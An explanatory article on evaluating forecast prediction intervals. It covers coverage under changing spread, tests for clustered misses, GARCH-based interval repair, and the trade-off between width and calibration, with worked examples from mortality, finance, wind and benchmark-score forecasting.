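Forecast intervals can cover too few outcomes in turbulent periods even when the overall standard deviation is right and the errors are normally distributed within each period. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods and 2 in turbulent ones, and each makes up half the record. The average variance is (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5, so the pooled standard deviation is √2.5, or 1.58. The nominal 95% interval then extends 1.96 × 1.58 = 3.10 either side of every forecast. This is 3.10 standard deviations in calm periods but only 1.55 in turbulent ones, which is less than the 1.96 needed for 95% coverage.

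| Nominal level | Coverage, calm | Coverage, turbulent | Coverage, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.4% | 40.6% | 56.0% |
| 80% | 95.7% | 68.9% | 82.3% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 87.9% | 93.8% |
| 99% | 99.995% | 95.8% | 97.9% |

In the turbulent half, the interval misses 12% of the time instead of 5%, and 98% of all misses fall there. Average coverage is still 93.8%, which most forecasters would be content with. Kupiec's test of average coverage would need about 2,900 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall from 95%.

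Widening every interval to a constant half-width of 3.30 gives 95% coverage overall, but still only 90.1% in turbulent periods. The correct half-widths are 1.96 in calm periods and 3.92 in turbulent ones. These average 2.94, so intervals that adjusted to the spread would be slightly narrower on average than the pooled ones.

### Telling a changing spread from heavy tails

Pooled errors from this example look heavy-tailed, although the errors in each period are normal. The average fourth power of a normal error is three times the square of its variance, so it is 3 in calm periods and 48 in turbulent ones. The pooled average is 25.5, and dividing it by the squared pooled variance, 6.25, gives a kurtosis of 4.08, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A t-distribution with between nine and ten degrees of freedom has the same kurtosis.

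Pooled coverage at several levels is misleading in the same way. The width factors fall from 1.14 at the 50% level to 0.90 at 99%, which is the usual pattern for heavy tails. A forecaster who switched to a Student-t multiplier on that evidence, with the matching degrees of freedom, would raise coverage of the 95% intervals in turbulent periods only from 87.9% to 88.5%.

A histogram can't distinguish a changing spread from heavy tails because it discards the order of the errors, but splitting the record by period can. In this example, the width factor is 1.58 at every nominal level in calm periods and 0.79 at every level in turbulent ones, so only the spread is wrong. If the errors were heavy-tailed with a constant spread, both groups would show the same factors as the whole record, falling as the nominal level rises. Real errors often have both faults, in which case the factors differ between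 groups and also fall within each one.

### Coverage by group

To test for a changing spread, the forecaster sorts the backtest into groups and calculates coverage in each. Season and forecast horizon are obvious ways to group the forecasts. If the interval widths vary, the forecaster can also group the intervals from narrowest to widest. If the widths track the real spread, coverage is the same in every group. If they vary more than the real spread does, coverage is too low among the narrow intervals and too high among the wide ones, as it was for Pernot's 99 molecules. Gaussian residual intervals with a constant width can't be sorted this way, but the forecaster can group them by the average size of the last few errors instead.

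As in any test of conditional calibration, the forecaster can't choose the groups after seeing the errors. If the forecaster labels weeks "turbulent" because their errors were large, even perfect intervals will have poor coverage in those weeks.

Testing several groups also raises the risk of a false alarm. With four seasons and a 5% risk in each, the chance that at least one season fails when all four have correct coverage is about 19%. One remedy is to test all four together at the 5% level by adding up their Kupiec statistics and comparing the sum with 9.49, the cutoff for a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom.

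Testing a well-chosen group can require far fewer forecasts than a pooled test. In the two-spread example, about 97 independent forecasts from turbulent periods give an 80% chance of rejecting the 95% interval. To supply these, the record would have to contain about 194 forecasts, compared with 2,900 for the pooled test.

### Weekly deaths in 23 countries

Ricarda Duerst and Jonas Schöley's *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* forecasts weekly deaths in 23 European countries up to two years ahead by fitting a long-term trend and a seasonal curve to five years of data. The conventional intervals for such a model use the negative binomial distribution, which describes counts that vary more than purely random events would. These intervals share a weakness with Gaussian residual intervals. The model assumes constant dispersion, so the interval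 is about as wide relative to the forecast in January as in October.

Duerst and Schöley compared them with two kinds of interval built from past out-of-sample errors. One used a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, and let its spread and skewness vary smoothly with the week of the year. The other used the raw quantiles of those errors. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals on the 2016–2018 data by season.

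| Intervals | Whole year | Dec–Feb | Mar–May | Jun–Aug | Sep–Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Past errors, skew-normal | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Past errors, raw quantiles | 86% | 86% | 82% | 86% | 91% |

The negative binomial intervals have the best coverage over the whole year, but they miss three times as often as they should in winter and only a fifth as often as they should in autumn. If errors relative to the forecast were roughly normal, these miss rates would imply a spread about 1.8 times as large in winter as in autumn. Duerst and Schöley attribute the seasonal pattern mainly to influenza, because the timing and severity of each winter's epidemic are hard to predict. Summer heatwaves have a smaller effect.

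The skew-normal intervals had more even coverage across the seasons, between 89% and 94%, but it was below 95% in every season. Their average interval score was better than that of the negative binomial intervals, 0.346 against 0.365, and they scored better in every season except summer. The raw quantiles did worse, possibly because they followed chance patterns in the calibration data too closely.

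The test years contain only about three winters, and a bad influenza season can affect many European countries at once. The four-point advantage of the skew-normal intervals in winter is therefore weak evidence that they would do better in other years. The 14-point gap between winter and autumn coverage is much larger, and influenza is a plausible reason to expect the gap to recur.

The choice of interval changes how unusual a given number of deaths looks. Journalists asked Duerst and Schöley about the winter of 2022/23, when German deaths were about 10% above expectation. With constant dispersion, a 10% excess is as surprising in January as in April. With the seasonal intervals, the chance that deaths in a French week exceed expectation by at least 10% in an ordinary year is up to 20% in winter and almost zero in spring. A health agency using the constant intervals would raise too many alarms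 in winter and might overlook a real problem in spring.

### Rolling coverage

Some changes in spread don't follow the calendar. A forecaster can look for them by calculating coverage over a window of 100 forecasts, moving the window forward one forecast at a time, and plotting the results.

Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, did this for three time-series foundation models: Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. These large models are trained on many different series so that they can forecast a new one without being fitted to it. One test used daily bicycle rentals in the Washington area. Over the whole test period, the models' 80% intervals covered between 78% and 82% of outcomes, depending on the model and how far ahead it forecast, but coverage fell below 60% in some windows of 100 forecasts. Errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks, and the models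 didn't widen their intervals enough.

Rolling coverage moves up and down even for perfect intervals. With 100 independent forecasts, the standard error of 80% coverage is 4 percentage points, so 74% is unremarkable. Neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 forecasts, which makes chance variation look like a slow drift. The lowest point on the plot is also the minimum over many windows, so it can fall well below 80% by chance.

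This plot shows forecasts 16 days ahead, and these overlap. If their errors overlapped as random-walk errors do, the standard error would be about 11 points, and a single fall to 60% would be weak evidence, although it would be five standard errors if the forecasts were independent. The seasonal pattern in coverage and in the size of the errors is better evidence, and so are the results at shorter horizons. One to four days ahead, rolling coverage was typically 7 to 8 points from 80%, compared with roughly 4 to 6 points expected by chance.

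Cho and Matteson summarize the plot by taking the root mean square of these distances. The result combines chance variation, any error in average coverage and real changes in coverage over time, so a forecaster should compare it with the value expected by chance rather than with zero.

### Christoffersen's tests for clustered misses

When the spread of errors changes slowly but the interval's width stays fixed, misses come in clusters. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most of the literature assumed a constant spread, "even when this is clearly violated", and tested only average coverage. His test also checks whether a miss is more likely after another miss.

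Clusters of misses can be more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones, because a bank that survives one unexpectedly large loss may not survive several in a row. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2003) cites a study by Berkowitz and O'Brien of six large US banks. The banks' losses exceeded their value-at-risk limits less often than expected, so the limits would have looked cautious in a check of average coverage. But the excess losses were large and appeared to cluster in time and across banks.

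The test sorts every result after the first by whether it was a hit or a miss and by what came just before it. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, sets out the formulas. Write T₀₁ for the number of misses that follow a hit and T₁₁ for the number that follow another miss. Similarly, T₀₀ counts hits that follow a hit, and T₁₀ counts hits that follow a miss. The miss rates are

after a hit: π₀₁ = T₀₁/(T₀₀ + T₀₁)

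after a miss: π₁₁ = T₁₁/(T₁₀ + T₁₁)

overall: π = (T₀₁ + T₁₁)/(T₀₀ + T₀₁ + T₁₀ + T₁₁)

If misses are independent, π₀₁ and π₁₁ should differ only by chance. The independence statistic measures how much better two separate rates fit the record than a single rate does:

LR(independence) = 2 × [ T₀₀ ln((1 − π₀₁)/(1 − π)) + T₀₁ ln(π₀₁/π) + T₁₀ ln((1 − π₁₁)/(1 − π)) + T₁₁ ln(π₁₁/π) ]

Any term with a count of zero is zero. The cutoff is 3.84, as in Kupiec's test.

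Suppose a forecaster has 201 one-day forecasts with 95% intervals, which give 200 transitions from one day to the next. Ten of the transitions end in a miss, and five of those misses come immediately after another miss. The first and last forecasts are hits.

| | Next result a hit | Next result a miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 185 | 5 | 2.6% |
| After a miss | 5 | 5 | 50% |

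The overall miss rate is 10/200, exactly 5%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. However, the chance of a miss rises to one in two immediately after another miss. The four terms of the independence statistic are 4.56, −3.21, −3.21 and 11.51, which add up to 9.65. Doubling this gives 19.3, far above the critical value of 3.84.

The chi-squared approximation is rough with only ten misses, but a direct count removes the doubt in this case. If ten misses fell at random among 200 days, the chance of five or more coming straight after another miss would be about 1 in 90,000. Closer results need more care because a single miss can decide the outcome. The statistic would be 3.1 if two of the ten misses came straight after another, and 7.2 if three did.

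Christoffersen's conditional-coverage test checks the average miss rate and the clustering of misses together. Its formula is the same as the independence test's, except that the claimed miss rate m replaces the observed rate π. The cutoff is 5.99, from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The statistic equals the independence statistic plus Kupiec's statistic for the same transitions, so a forecaster can see which part produced a high value. In the example, it is 19.3 + 0 = 19.3.

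For short records, Pajhede recommends replacing the standard cutoff with a simulation. The forecaster generates thousands of records of independent results with the claimed miss rate, calculates the statistic for each, and checks how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the observed one. With 500 forecasts of a correct 99% limit, for example, the standard cutoff rejected that limit 1.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

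These tests apply directly to one-step forecasts. With overlapping four-week forecasts, the shop would have to run them on every fourth forecast.

### What a first-order test overlooks

Christoffersen's test compares each result only with the one just before it. Suppose a shop forecasts its sales every day, and Saturdays are much harder to predict than other days. If it uses one standard deviation for the whole week, nearly all the misses will fall on Saturdays. Those misses are at least seven days apart, so a miss almost never comes the day after another, and the test finds no clustering.

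Clements and Taylor (2003) raised this problem in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* for share-index futures, whose volatility follows a regular pattern through the trading day. They found the first-order test inappropriate for such data. One of their alternatives is a regression that tests whether the chance of a miss depends on the time of day. The other modifies Christoffersen's test to check for dependence between results one full cycle apart. For the shop, that would mean comparing each result with the one a week earlier.

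The first-order test is also weak when turbulent periods are long but the misses within them are scattered. In the two-spread example, about one forecast in eight is a miss during a turbulent period, so most misses still follow a hit.

Later tests also use misses from earlier periods. Pajhede's version keeps the formula but replaces "after a miss" with "after at least one miss in the last k periods". The best k depends on how long the clusters last, which the forecaster usually doesn't know. For daily data, he suggests setting k to 5, 10 or 20, which is roughly a week, two weeks or a month of trading.

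Christoffersen and Pelletier test for clustering using the gaps between misses. If a 95% interval is correct, the average gap is 20 periods, and the chance of a miss in the next period is 5% however long ago the last one was. Clustering produces too many short gaps and too many very long ones. They fit a Weibull distribution to the gaps. When its parameter b is 1, the chance of a miss is constant, and when b is below 1, the chance falls as the gap lengthens, which indicates clustering. In their simulations, tests based on gaps had more power than the first-order tests in many realistic cases.

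*Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) divides the record into blocks and recommends 25 forecasts per block. For a 95% interval, the number of misses in a block should follow a binomial distribution with an average of 1.25 and a variance of 1.19. When misses cluster, many blocks have none and others have four or five, which raises the variance even if the average is right. The simplest version of the paper's joint test checks both the average and the variance.

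The test was tried on simulated daily share returns whose volatility changed over time. The forecasting method set a one-sided 95% limit on losses at a percentile of the last 250 returns, so the limit reacted slowly when volatility rose. Pajhede cites a survey in which 73% of the banks that disclosed their method used this approach, called historical simulation. The table gives the share of simulated records in which each test rejected the limit.

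| Number of forecasts | Kupiec's test | Christoffersen's joint test | Block test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 23% | 34% | 52% |
| 500 | 15% | 33% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 44% | 91% |
| 1,500 | 13% | 50% | 97% |

Kupiec's test does worse with longer records because the average coverage of historical simulation gets close to 95% as calm and turbulent periods balance out. The other two tests improve, but Christoffersen's still misses the fault half the time with 1,500 forecasts, or about six years of trading days. In Pajhede's simulations, which used a similar setup, looking back ten days instead of one roughly doubled the rejection rate with 1,000 forecasts. These figures depend on how the simulated volatility behaves, so they are a better guide to how the tests rank than to the power a forecaster will get.

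Dumitrescu and colleagues also applied the tests to 250 one-day forecasts of returns on the Nikkei share index, ending in February 1992. The 95% intervals came from a linear model, which an earlier test had shown to be wrong for these data. Kupiec's test (p = 0.19) and Christoffersen's joint test (p = 0.34) didn't reject the intervals, but the block test did (p = 0.002).

Every test in this group reduces an error to a hit or a miss. This is unavoidable for a bank supervisor who sees only the limits and the misses, but forecasters usually have their own errors and can check whether large ones tend to follow large ones. If the periods in the two-spread example are long, the correlation between consecutive results is about 0.06 for hits and misses and about 0.15 for absolute errors. Detecting the first with 80% power takes roughly 2,000 forecasts, and detecting the second takes about 350.

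### Forecasting the variance

The solution is to estimate the spread separately for each forecast. If the spread follows the calendar, the forecaster can calculate one standard deviation for holiday weeks and another for ordinary weeks, or let it vary smoothly through the year, as Duerst and Schöley did. When volatile periods come at irregular times, recent errors are often the best evidence that one has begun.

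The standard model for this is GARCH, short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity. Tim Bollerslev introduced it in 1986 as an extension of a model by Robert Engle. The simplest version forecasts the variance for period t from the previous period's error, e, and the previous variance forecast:

s²ₜ = ω + a × e²ₜ₋₁ + b × s²ₜ₋₁

The weight a determines how strongly the forecast reacts to the latest error, and b determines how slowly the effect fades. The constant ω keeps the variance from shrinking to zero. If a + b is less than 1, the variance tends to return to a long-run level of ω/(1 − a − b). The forecaster normally uses software to find the values of ω, a and b that make the past errors most probable.

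Suppose the shop's errors have a long-run standard deviation of 12, so the long-run variance is 144, and the fitted values are ω = 14.4, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. In week 1 the variance forecast is at its long-run level, and sales come in 36 units above the point forecast. The variance forecast for week 2 is

14.4 + 0.2 × 36² + 0.7 × 144 = 374.4

and its square root, 19.3, is the new standard deviation. The following weeks continue in the same way.

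| Week | Standard deviation | 95% interval, either side of the forecast | Error that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 23.5 | +36 |
| 2 | 19.3 | 37.9 | −10 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 33.7 | +5 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 29.5 | −8 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 26.7 | |

The week 1 interval still misses the actual value, because nothing in the model's inputs indicated that a large error was coming. A calendar-based spread would have done better if week 1 had been a public holiday.

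Further ahead, the variance forecast moves back towards its long-run level. For h steps ahead it is

long-run variance + (a + b)ʰ⁻¹ × (next period's variance − long-run variance)

At the end of week 1, the GARCH standard deviation for the shop's forecast error is 19.3 one week ahead and 15.3 ten weeks ahead. At long horizons it is close to the pooled spread, so GARCH adds less there.

### GARCH against adaptive conformal methods

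Cho and Matteson apply GARCH to intervals that another model has already produced. They do it separately for each horizon.

1. Take the last 256 forecasts whose outcomes are known, and divide each error by the standard deviation implied by the model's own forecast distribution.
2. Fit several versions of GARCH to these standardized errors, some with normal errors and some with a skewed t-distribution. Fit them on the first 80% of the errors, keep the version with the most accurate coverage on the remaining 20%, and refit it on all 256.
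3. Forecast the standard deviation of the next standardized error. A value of 1.5 means that errors are currently about 1.5 times as large as the model claims.
4. Multiply the model's claimed standard deviation by this factor, and set the limits with the quantiles of the fitted error distribution.

For a Gaussian residual interval, the claimed standard deviation is the same every time, so the forecaster can apply GARCH directly to the errors.

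They compared the repair with several conformal methods, which take interval widths from past errors. Two of these, adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking, also adjust the interval after every hit or miss. The next table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between coverage over 100 forecasts and the nominal 80%. Each figure covers forecasts one to four days ahead and averages the results for the three foundation models.

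| Daily series | Models' own intervals | Adaptive conformal inference | Quantile tracking | Quantile tracking, fastest setting | GARCH repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, Washington | 7.8 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| Flow of the Colorado River | 10.1 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 6.1 |
| Electricity demand, New York | 8.8 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, Pasadena | 8.1 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 6.4 |

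On all four series, the GARCH repair brought rolling coverage closer to 80% than the models' own intervals did, and its average coverage stayed between 78% and 82%. On bicycle rentals and electricity demand, the remaining variation was about what chance would produce.

Cho and Matteson attribute GARCH's advantage to how it responds to a miss. Quantile tracking widens the interval by the same amount whether the outcome was just outside it or far outside. GARCH uses the squared error, so a very large miss widens the next interval a lot. Cho and Matteson prove that after a large enough jump in the spread, GARCH's next interval is very likely to be closer to the correct width than quantile tracking's. The proof assumes that the first error after the jump is typical of the new spread, and it applies to only one forecast.

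The comparison between the GARCH repair and the two adaptive methods is less one-sided than the default settings suggest. Both adaptive methods have a setting for how quickly they react, and in these short-horizon results each did better every time Cho and Matteson raised it. At the fastest setting they tried, quantile tracking matched the GARCH repair on nitrogen dioxide one to four days ahead and beat it 9 to 16 days ahead, by 7.5 points to 9.5. Even faster settings might have done better. The GARCH repair also starts from the foundation model's forecast spread for each day, while the adaptive methods, as Cho and Matteson describe them, seem to use only past errors. Part of GARCH's advantage may come from this extra information, and its absence would help explain why the adaptive methods often did worse than the models' own intervals.

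The repair did less well at higher nominal levels. On the Colorado River, its 95% intervals covered only 91% to 92% of outcomes one to four days ahead and 88% to 89% at 9 to 16 days. Adaptive conformal inference covered 94% to 95% and 91% to 92% over the same horizons, though its median interval was more than three times as wide. Cho and Matteson attribute the low coverage at long horizons to the variance forecast returning to its long-run level, and add that 95% limits are more sensitive than 80% limits to a wrong error distribution.

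A single outlier can also make GARCH widen its intervals for weeks when the usual spread of errors hasn't changed. If a bulk order takes the shop's sales 100 units above the forecast, the model with a = 0.2 raises the standard deviation from 12 to 46, and the next 95% interval extends 90 units either side. After five more weeks with errors of 12 units each, it still extends 43 units. Fitting GARCH with heavy-tailed errors usually lowers a when the record contains isolated outliers, which reduces this unnecessary widening but also slows the response when the spread really does increase.

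## Why coverage must be read together with width

Adaptive conformal inference had better coverage than the GARCH repair at the 95% level for the Colorado River, but its intervals were typically more than three times as wide.

Correct coverage alone is weak evidence of a good forecast, because a forecaster can achieve it without using any data. Issuing an unbounded interval 95% of the time and an empty one the other 5% gives 95% coverage, since the unbounded interval always contains the outcome and the empty one never does. A shop could do much the same with finite limits by forecasting sales of 0 to 10,000 units in 95% of weeks and −2 to −1 in the rest. If it picks the weeks at random, its misses are independent and occur at the right rate, so Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests will reject its intervals no more often than they reject perfect ones. Sorting the forecasts by width would reveal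 the problem, but more plausible forecasts can be just as well calibrated on average and still be poor.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Narrow intervals are desirable only if they contain the outcome at their nominal rate.

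They illustrated the need for this with a simulation of 10,000 periods. In each period, the computer draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. In weather forecasting, μ would be everything that today's conditions reveal about tomorrow. Four forecasters compete:

- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution.
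- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but blends the correct distribution equally with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster passes each job at random to one of three students. One forecasts half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and the third has the right centre but a standard deviation 30% too large.

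| Forecaster | Coverage, 50% interval | Coverage, 90% interval | Average width, 50% | Average width, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 |

Interval width distinguishes the four forecasters, but coverage and a check of the whole forecast distribution do not. The climatological forecaster's intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's because they ignore μ.

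Gneiting and colleagues found a similar pattern in real two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed for a wind farm on the Oregon-Washington border. They compared three methods on 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. The first, persistence, takes the latest wind speed as the forecast and adds the 19 most recent errors to form a distribution. The second is a standard autoregressive model. The third, the regime-switching space-time method, also uses measurements from two other weather towers and fits a separate model to each wind regime.

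| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width, metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 89.2% | 7.51 |
| Autoregressive | 90.4% | 6.55 |
| Regime-switching | 88.4% | 5.31 |

The regime-switching method has the worst coverage and the narrowest intervals. With this many forecasts, its shortfall of 1.6 points is probably real, but if the errors were normal, widening the intervals by about 5% would bring coverage to 90%. They would still be about 15% narrower than the autoregressive intervals. Gneiting and colleagues also ranked this method first, using a score for the whole forecast distribution, and the method beat the autoregressive model in every month.

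They warn that average width is not enough when the spread of errors changes over time, and recommend plotting the distribution of widths for each method. In the wind data, the persistence intervals varied most in width.

The principle also depends on which kind of calibration the forecaster requires. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that maximizing sharpness leads to the ideal forecast if the calibration requirement is strict enough, and they show that average calibration is not strict enough. In the earlier example with calm and turbulent periods, the correct 95% intervals have an average half-width of 2.94. Half-widths of 2.16 in calm periods and 3.63 in turbulent ones also give 95% coverage overall, but average only 2.90. They are narrower on average because they cover 97% of outcomes in calm periods and 93% in turbulent ones, where each extra point of coverage requires more width.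 A forecaster who minimized width subject only to average coverage would therefore choose intervals that are too narrow when the risk is greatest.

### The interval score

Winkler proposed the interval score in 1972. For an interval with nominal level 1 − α, it is

width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval

and lower is better. The distance is zero for a hit. The multiplier 2/α is 40 for a 95% interval and 10 for an 80% interval.

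In the shop's backtest, the first 95% interval ran from 176.5 to 223.5, and sales were 229, which is 5.5 units above the upper limit. The interval's width was 47, so its score was 47 + 40 × 5.5 = 267. The next interval contained the outcome, so its score was just its width, 56.3.

To see why this formula rewards the right width, suppose the errors are standard normal and the interval runs from −k to k. The width is 2k. The average distance by which outcomes exceed the upper limit, counting hits as zero, is

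∫ (x − k)φ(x) dx = φ(k) − k[1 − Φ(k)]

where the integral runs from k to infinity, φ is the normal density and Φ(k) is the probability of a value below k. Outcomes below −k contribute the same amount. The expected score is therefore

E(k) = 2k + (4/α) × { φ(k) − k[1 − Φ(k)] }

The derivative with respect to k is

2 − (4/α)[1 − Φ(k)]

which is zero when 1 − Φ(k) = α/2. The second derivative, (4/α)φ(k), is positive, so this is a minimum. At the 95% level, the best k leaves 2.5% of outcomes above the interval, which gives 1.96.

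| Half-width k | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 86.6% | 3.00 | 2.34 | 5.34 |
| 1.96 | 95.0% | 3.92 | 0.76 | 4.68 |
| 2.5 | 98.8% | 5.00 | 0.16 | 5.16 |

The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Raising the upper limit by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α times that amount when the outcome lies above the limit. These two effects balance on average when the probability of an outcome above the limit is α/2. The same reasoning applies to outcomes below the lower limit. For a 95% interval, forecasters therefore minimize their expected score by reporting the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles they believe in.

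The shop's alternation between intervals of 0 to 10,000 and −2 to −1 would score about 9,900 on average, far worse than the 56 for correct intervals if sales vary around 200 with a standard deviation of 12. The score also ranks the intervals for the calm and turbulent periods correctly. The correct intervals average 7.01, and the slightly narrower ones that shift misses into turbulent periods average 7.11. The pooled Gaussian intervals average 8.30, a larger gap than one would expect from their overall coverage of 93.8% and an average width only 5% above that of the correct intervals.

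### Why a good score does not show calibration

Suppose one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1, but the half-width of its 95% intervals is only 1.5. A rival with less information makes errors with a standard deviation of 1.25 and issues correct 95% intervals. The first forecaster's expected score is 5.34 and the rival's is 1.25 × 4.68 = 5.84, where lower is better. The first forecaster rightly scores better because it has more information, but its intervals miss 13% of the time, more than twice the 5% a user would expect. A user who knows both the score and the miss rate can choose the first forecaster and widen its intervals, which would lower the expected score to 4.68.

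A single score also has no natural target, whereas the shop can compare coverage directly with 95%. An average score of 70 could reflect faulty intervals or sales that are hard to predict, and the shop can't tell which. The score also changes fairly little when the widths are slightly wrong. Making correct 95% intervals 10% narrower raises the miss rate from 5% to 7.8% but the expected score by only about 2%.

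Like coverage, the score has sampling error. For most forecasts it equals the interval's width, but a few incur a large penalty. With correct 95% intervals and standard normal errors, individual scores have a standard deviation of 4.5, almost as large as their average. Comparing two methods on the same outcomes removes some of this noise. Even so, it takes about 320 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing that half-widths of 1.96 score better than half-widths of 2.5.

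The choice of level can also change the ranking of imperfect forecasts. In the simulation with four forecasters, Hamill's forecaster has a better expected interval score than the unfocused one at the 50% level, 2.77 against 2.85. At the 90% level the unfocused forecaster has the better score, 4.58 against 4.61. The ideal forecaster has the best score at both levels.

Data in small whole numbers give another reason to report coverage and the score separately. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) gives an example that could describe a spare part that sells 0, 1, 2 or 3 units a week, with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four 80% intervals are equally correct by the usual definition. The narrowest, 1 to 2, covers 80% of outcomes and the widest, 0 to 3, covers all of them, yet all four have an expected score of 3. A forecaster who knew the exact probabilities and reported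 0 to 3 would fail a test for 80% coverage.

### Replication results and AI benchmark scores

Two studies from 2026 show how coverage and width can give different impressions of the same forecasts. In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used published psychology experiments to forecast the results of laboratories repeating those experiments. Their first test used 104 estimates of how strongly babies prefer the way adults speak to infants over ordinary adult speech. The estimates are in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

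One model, a meta-regression, adjusts the forecast for features of each experiment, such as the babies' age. A simpler model makes the same forecast for every laboratory. Li and colleagues built 95% intervals for each model in two ways, from a smoothed distribution of the published effects and from a formula based on Student's t-distribution. They tested each version with and without a correction for journals' preference for positive, statistically significant results. The table gives four of the eight combinations.

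| Model | Type of interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-regression | Smoothed distribution | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| Meta-regression | Student's t | 100% | 5.27 |
| Simple model | Student's t | 100% | 2.56 |
| Meta-regression, corrected | Smoothed distribution | 95.2% | 2.15 |

The first two rows use the same point forecasts. The second has higher coverage, but an interval 5.27 wide is of little use to a laboratory. Centred on the published average of 0.69, it would run from −1.9 to 3.3, from a very large preference for adult speech to a very large preference for infant speech. The simple model also covered every outcome, with intervals less than half as wide.

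The interval score would probably favour the narrower intervals in the first row over the wider ones in the second. The wider intervals missed no outcomes, so their score equals their width, 5.27. The narrower ones missed 12 of 104 outcomes and would score worse only if those outcomes fell, on average, more than 0.57 outside the limits.

The last row shows that coverage can improve without wider intervals. The uncorrected meta-regression forecasts were too high for 87.5% of the estimates. Correcting for publication bias moved the intervals down, which raised coverage to 95.2% even though the intervals became narrower. The estimates come from a single collection of laboratories and share any error in the model, so they are weak evidence that the corrected method will always be this well calibrated. In a second test, with 33 estimates of whether babies prefer helpful characters, the corrected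 method's coverage was only 87.9%, with an average width of 2.62. The t-based meta-regression intervals again covered every estimate, but their average widths were 6.30 and 9.63, and Li and colleagues call them "largely uninformative".

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, show the opposite case, in which forecasts improve but coverage stays the same. They collected public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks (standard tests) and built a method to predict the missing scores from the known ones. In one experiment, they took 23 benchmarks with at least 30 known scores each, hid ten scores per benchmark, and varied how many of the remaining scores they gave the method. They used conformal intervals with a nominal level of 80%.

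| Known scores per benchmark | Coverage | Median width, points | Median absolute error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 80.0% | 23.3 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 79.8% | 23.0 | 4.7 |

Coverage hardly changes because the method sets the widths to reach 80% however many scores are known. The extra scores narrowed the intervals, but someone who saw only the coverage column would conclude that they were useless. Most of the narrowing came from the first few extra scores. Going from five known scores to ten narrowed the median interval by 7 points, while going from 15 to 20 narrowed it by only 0.3.

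### Whether intervals can be ranked at all

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, call the general problem of ranking interval forecasts "perhaps unsolvable". They consider a researcher who has two long records of intervals with the same nominal level but does not know which quantiles the forecasters used as limits. A 95% interval might leave 2.5% of outcomes beyond each end, or 1% below and 4% above, or all 5% on one side.

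Askanazi and colleagues accept the usual advice to prefer the shorter intervals if both sets are calibrated and their misses are independent. Otherwise the researcher needs a rule for trading width against coverage, and simple rules can fail badly. Suppose the shop gives an interval one point for a hit and subtracts 0.03 points per unit of width. Its correct interval, with a standard deviation of 12, gains 0.95 points on average and loses 1.41. An interval of zero width gains and loses nothing, so it scores higher. This problem is known as Casella's paradox. A penalty of 0.01 would avoid it only while the standard deviation stayed below about 24.

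The interval score avoids the paradox, but Askanazi and colleagues object to it too. They take a distribution between 0 and 1 that is most concentrated at zero and has a long right tail, and compare two nominal 75% intervals. The last row adds the interval that leaves 12.5% of outcomes beyond each end.

| Interval | Width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest correct interval, 0 to 0.129 | 0.129 | 75% | 0.288 |
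| Faulty interval, 0.023 to 0.214 | 0.190 | 70% | 0.262 |
| Equal-tailed interval, 0.013 to 0.188 | 0.174 | 75% | 0.255 |

The faulty interval gets a better score than the shortest one, although it is wider and covers too little. The shortest interval puts all its misses above the upper limit, which leaves 25% of outcomes there, while the score's penalty is set for an interval that leaves 12.5%. A forecaster who tried to provide the shortest calibrated interval would therefore score worse because their target differed from the researcher's.

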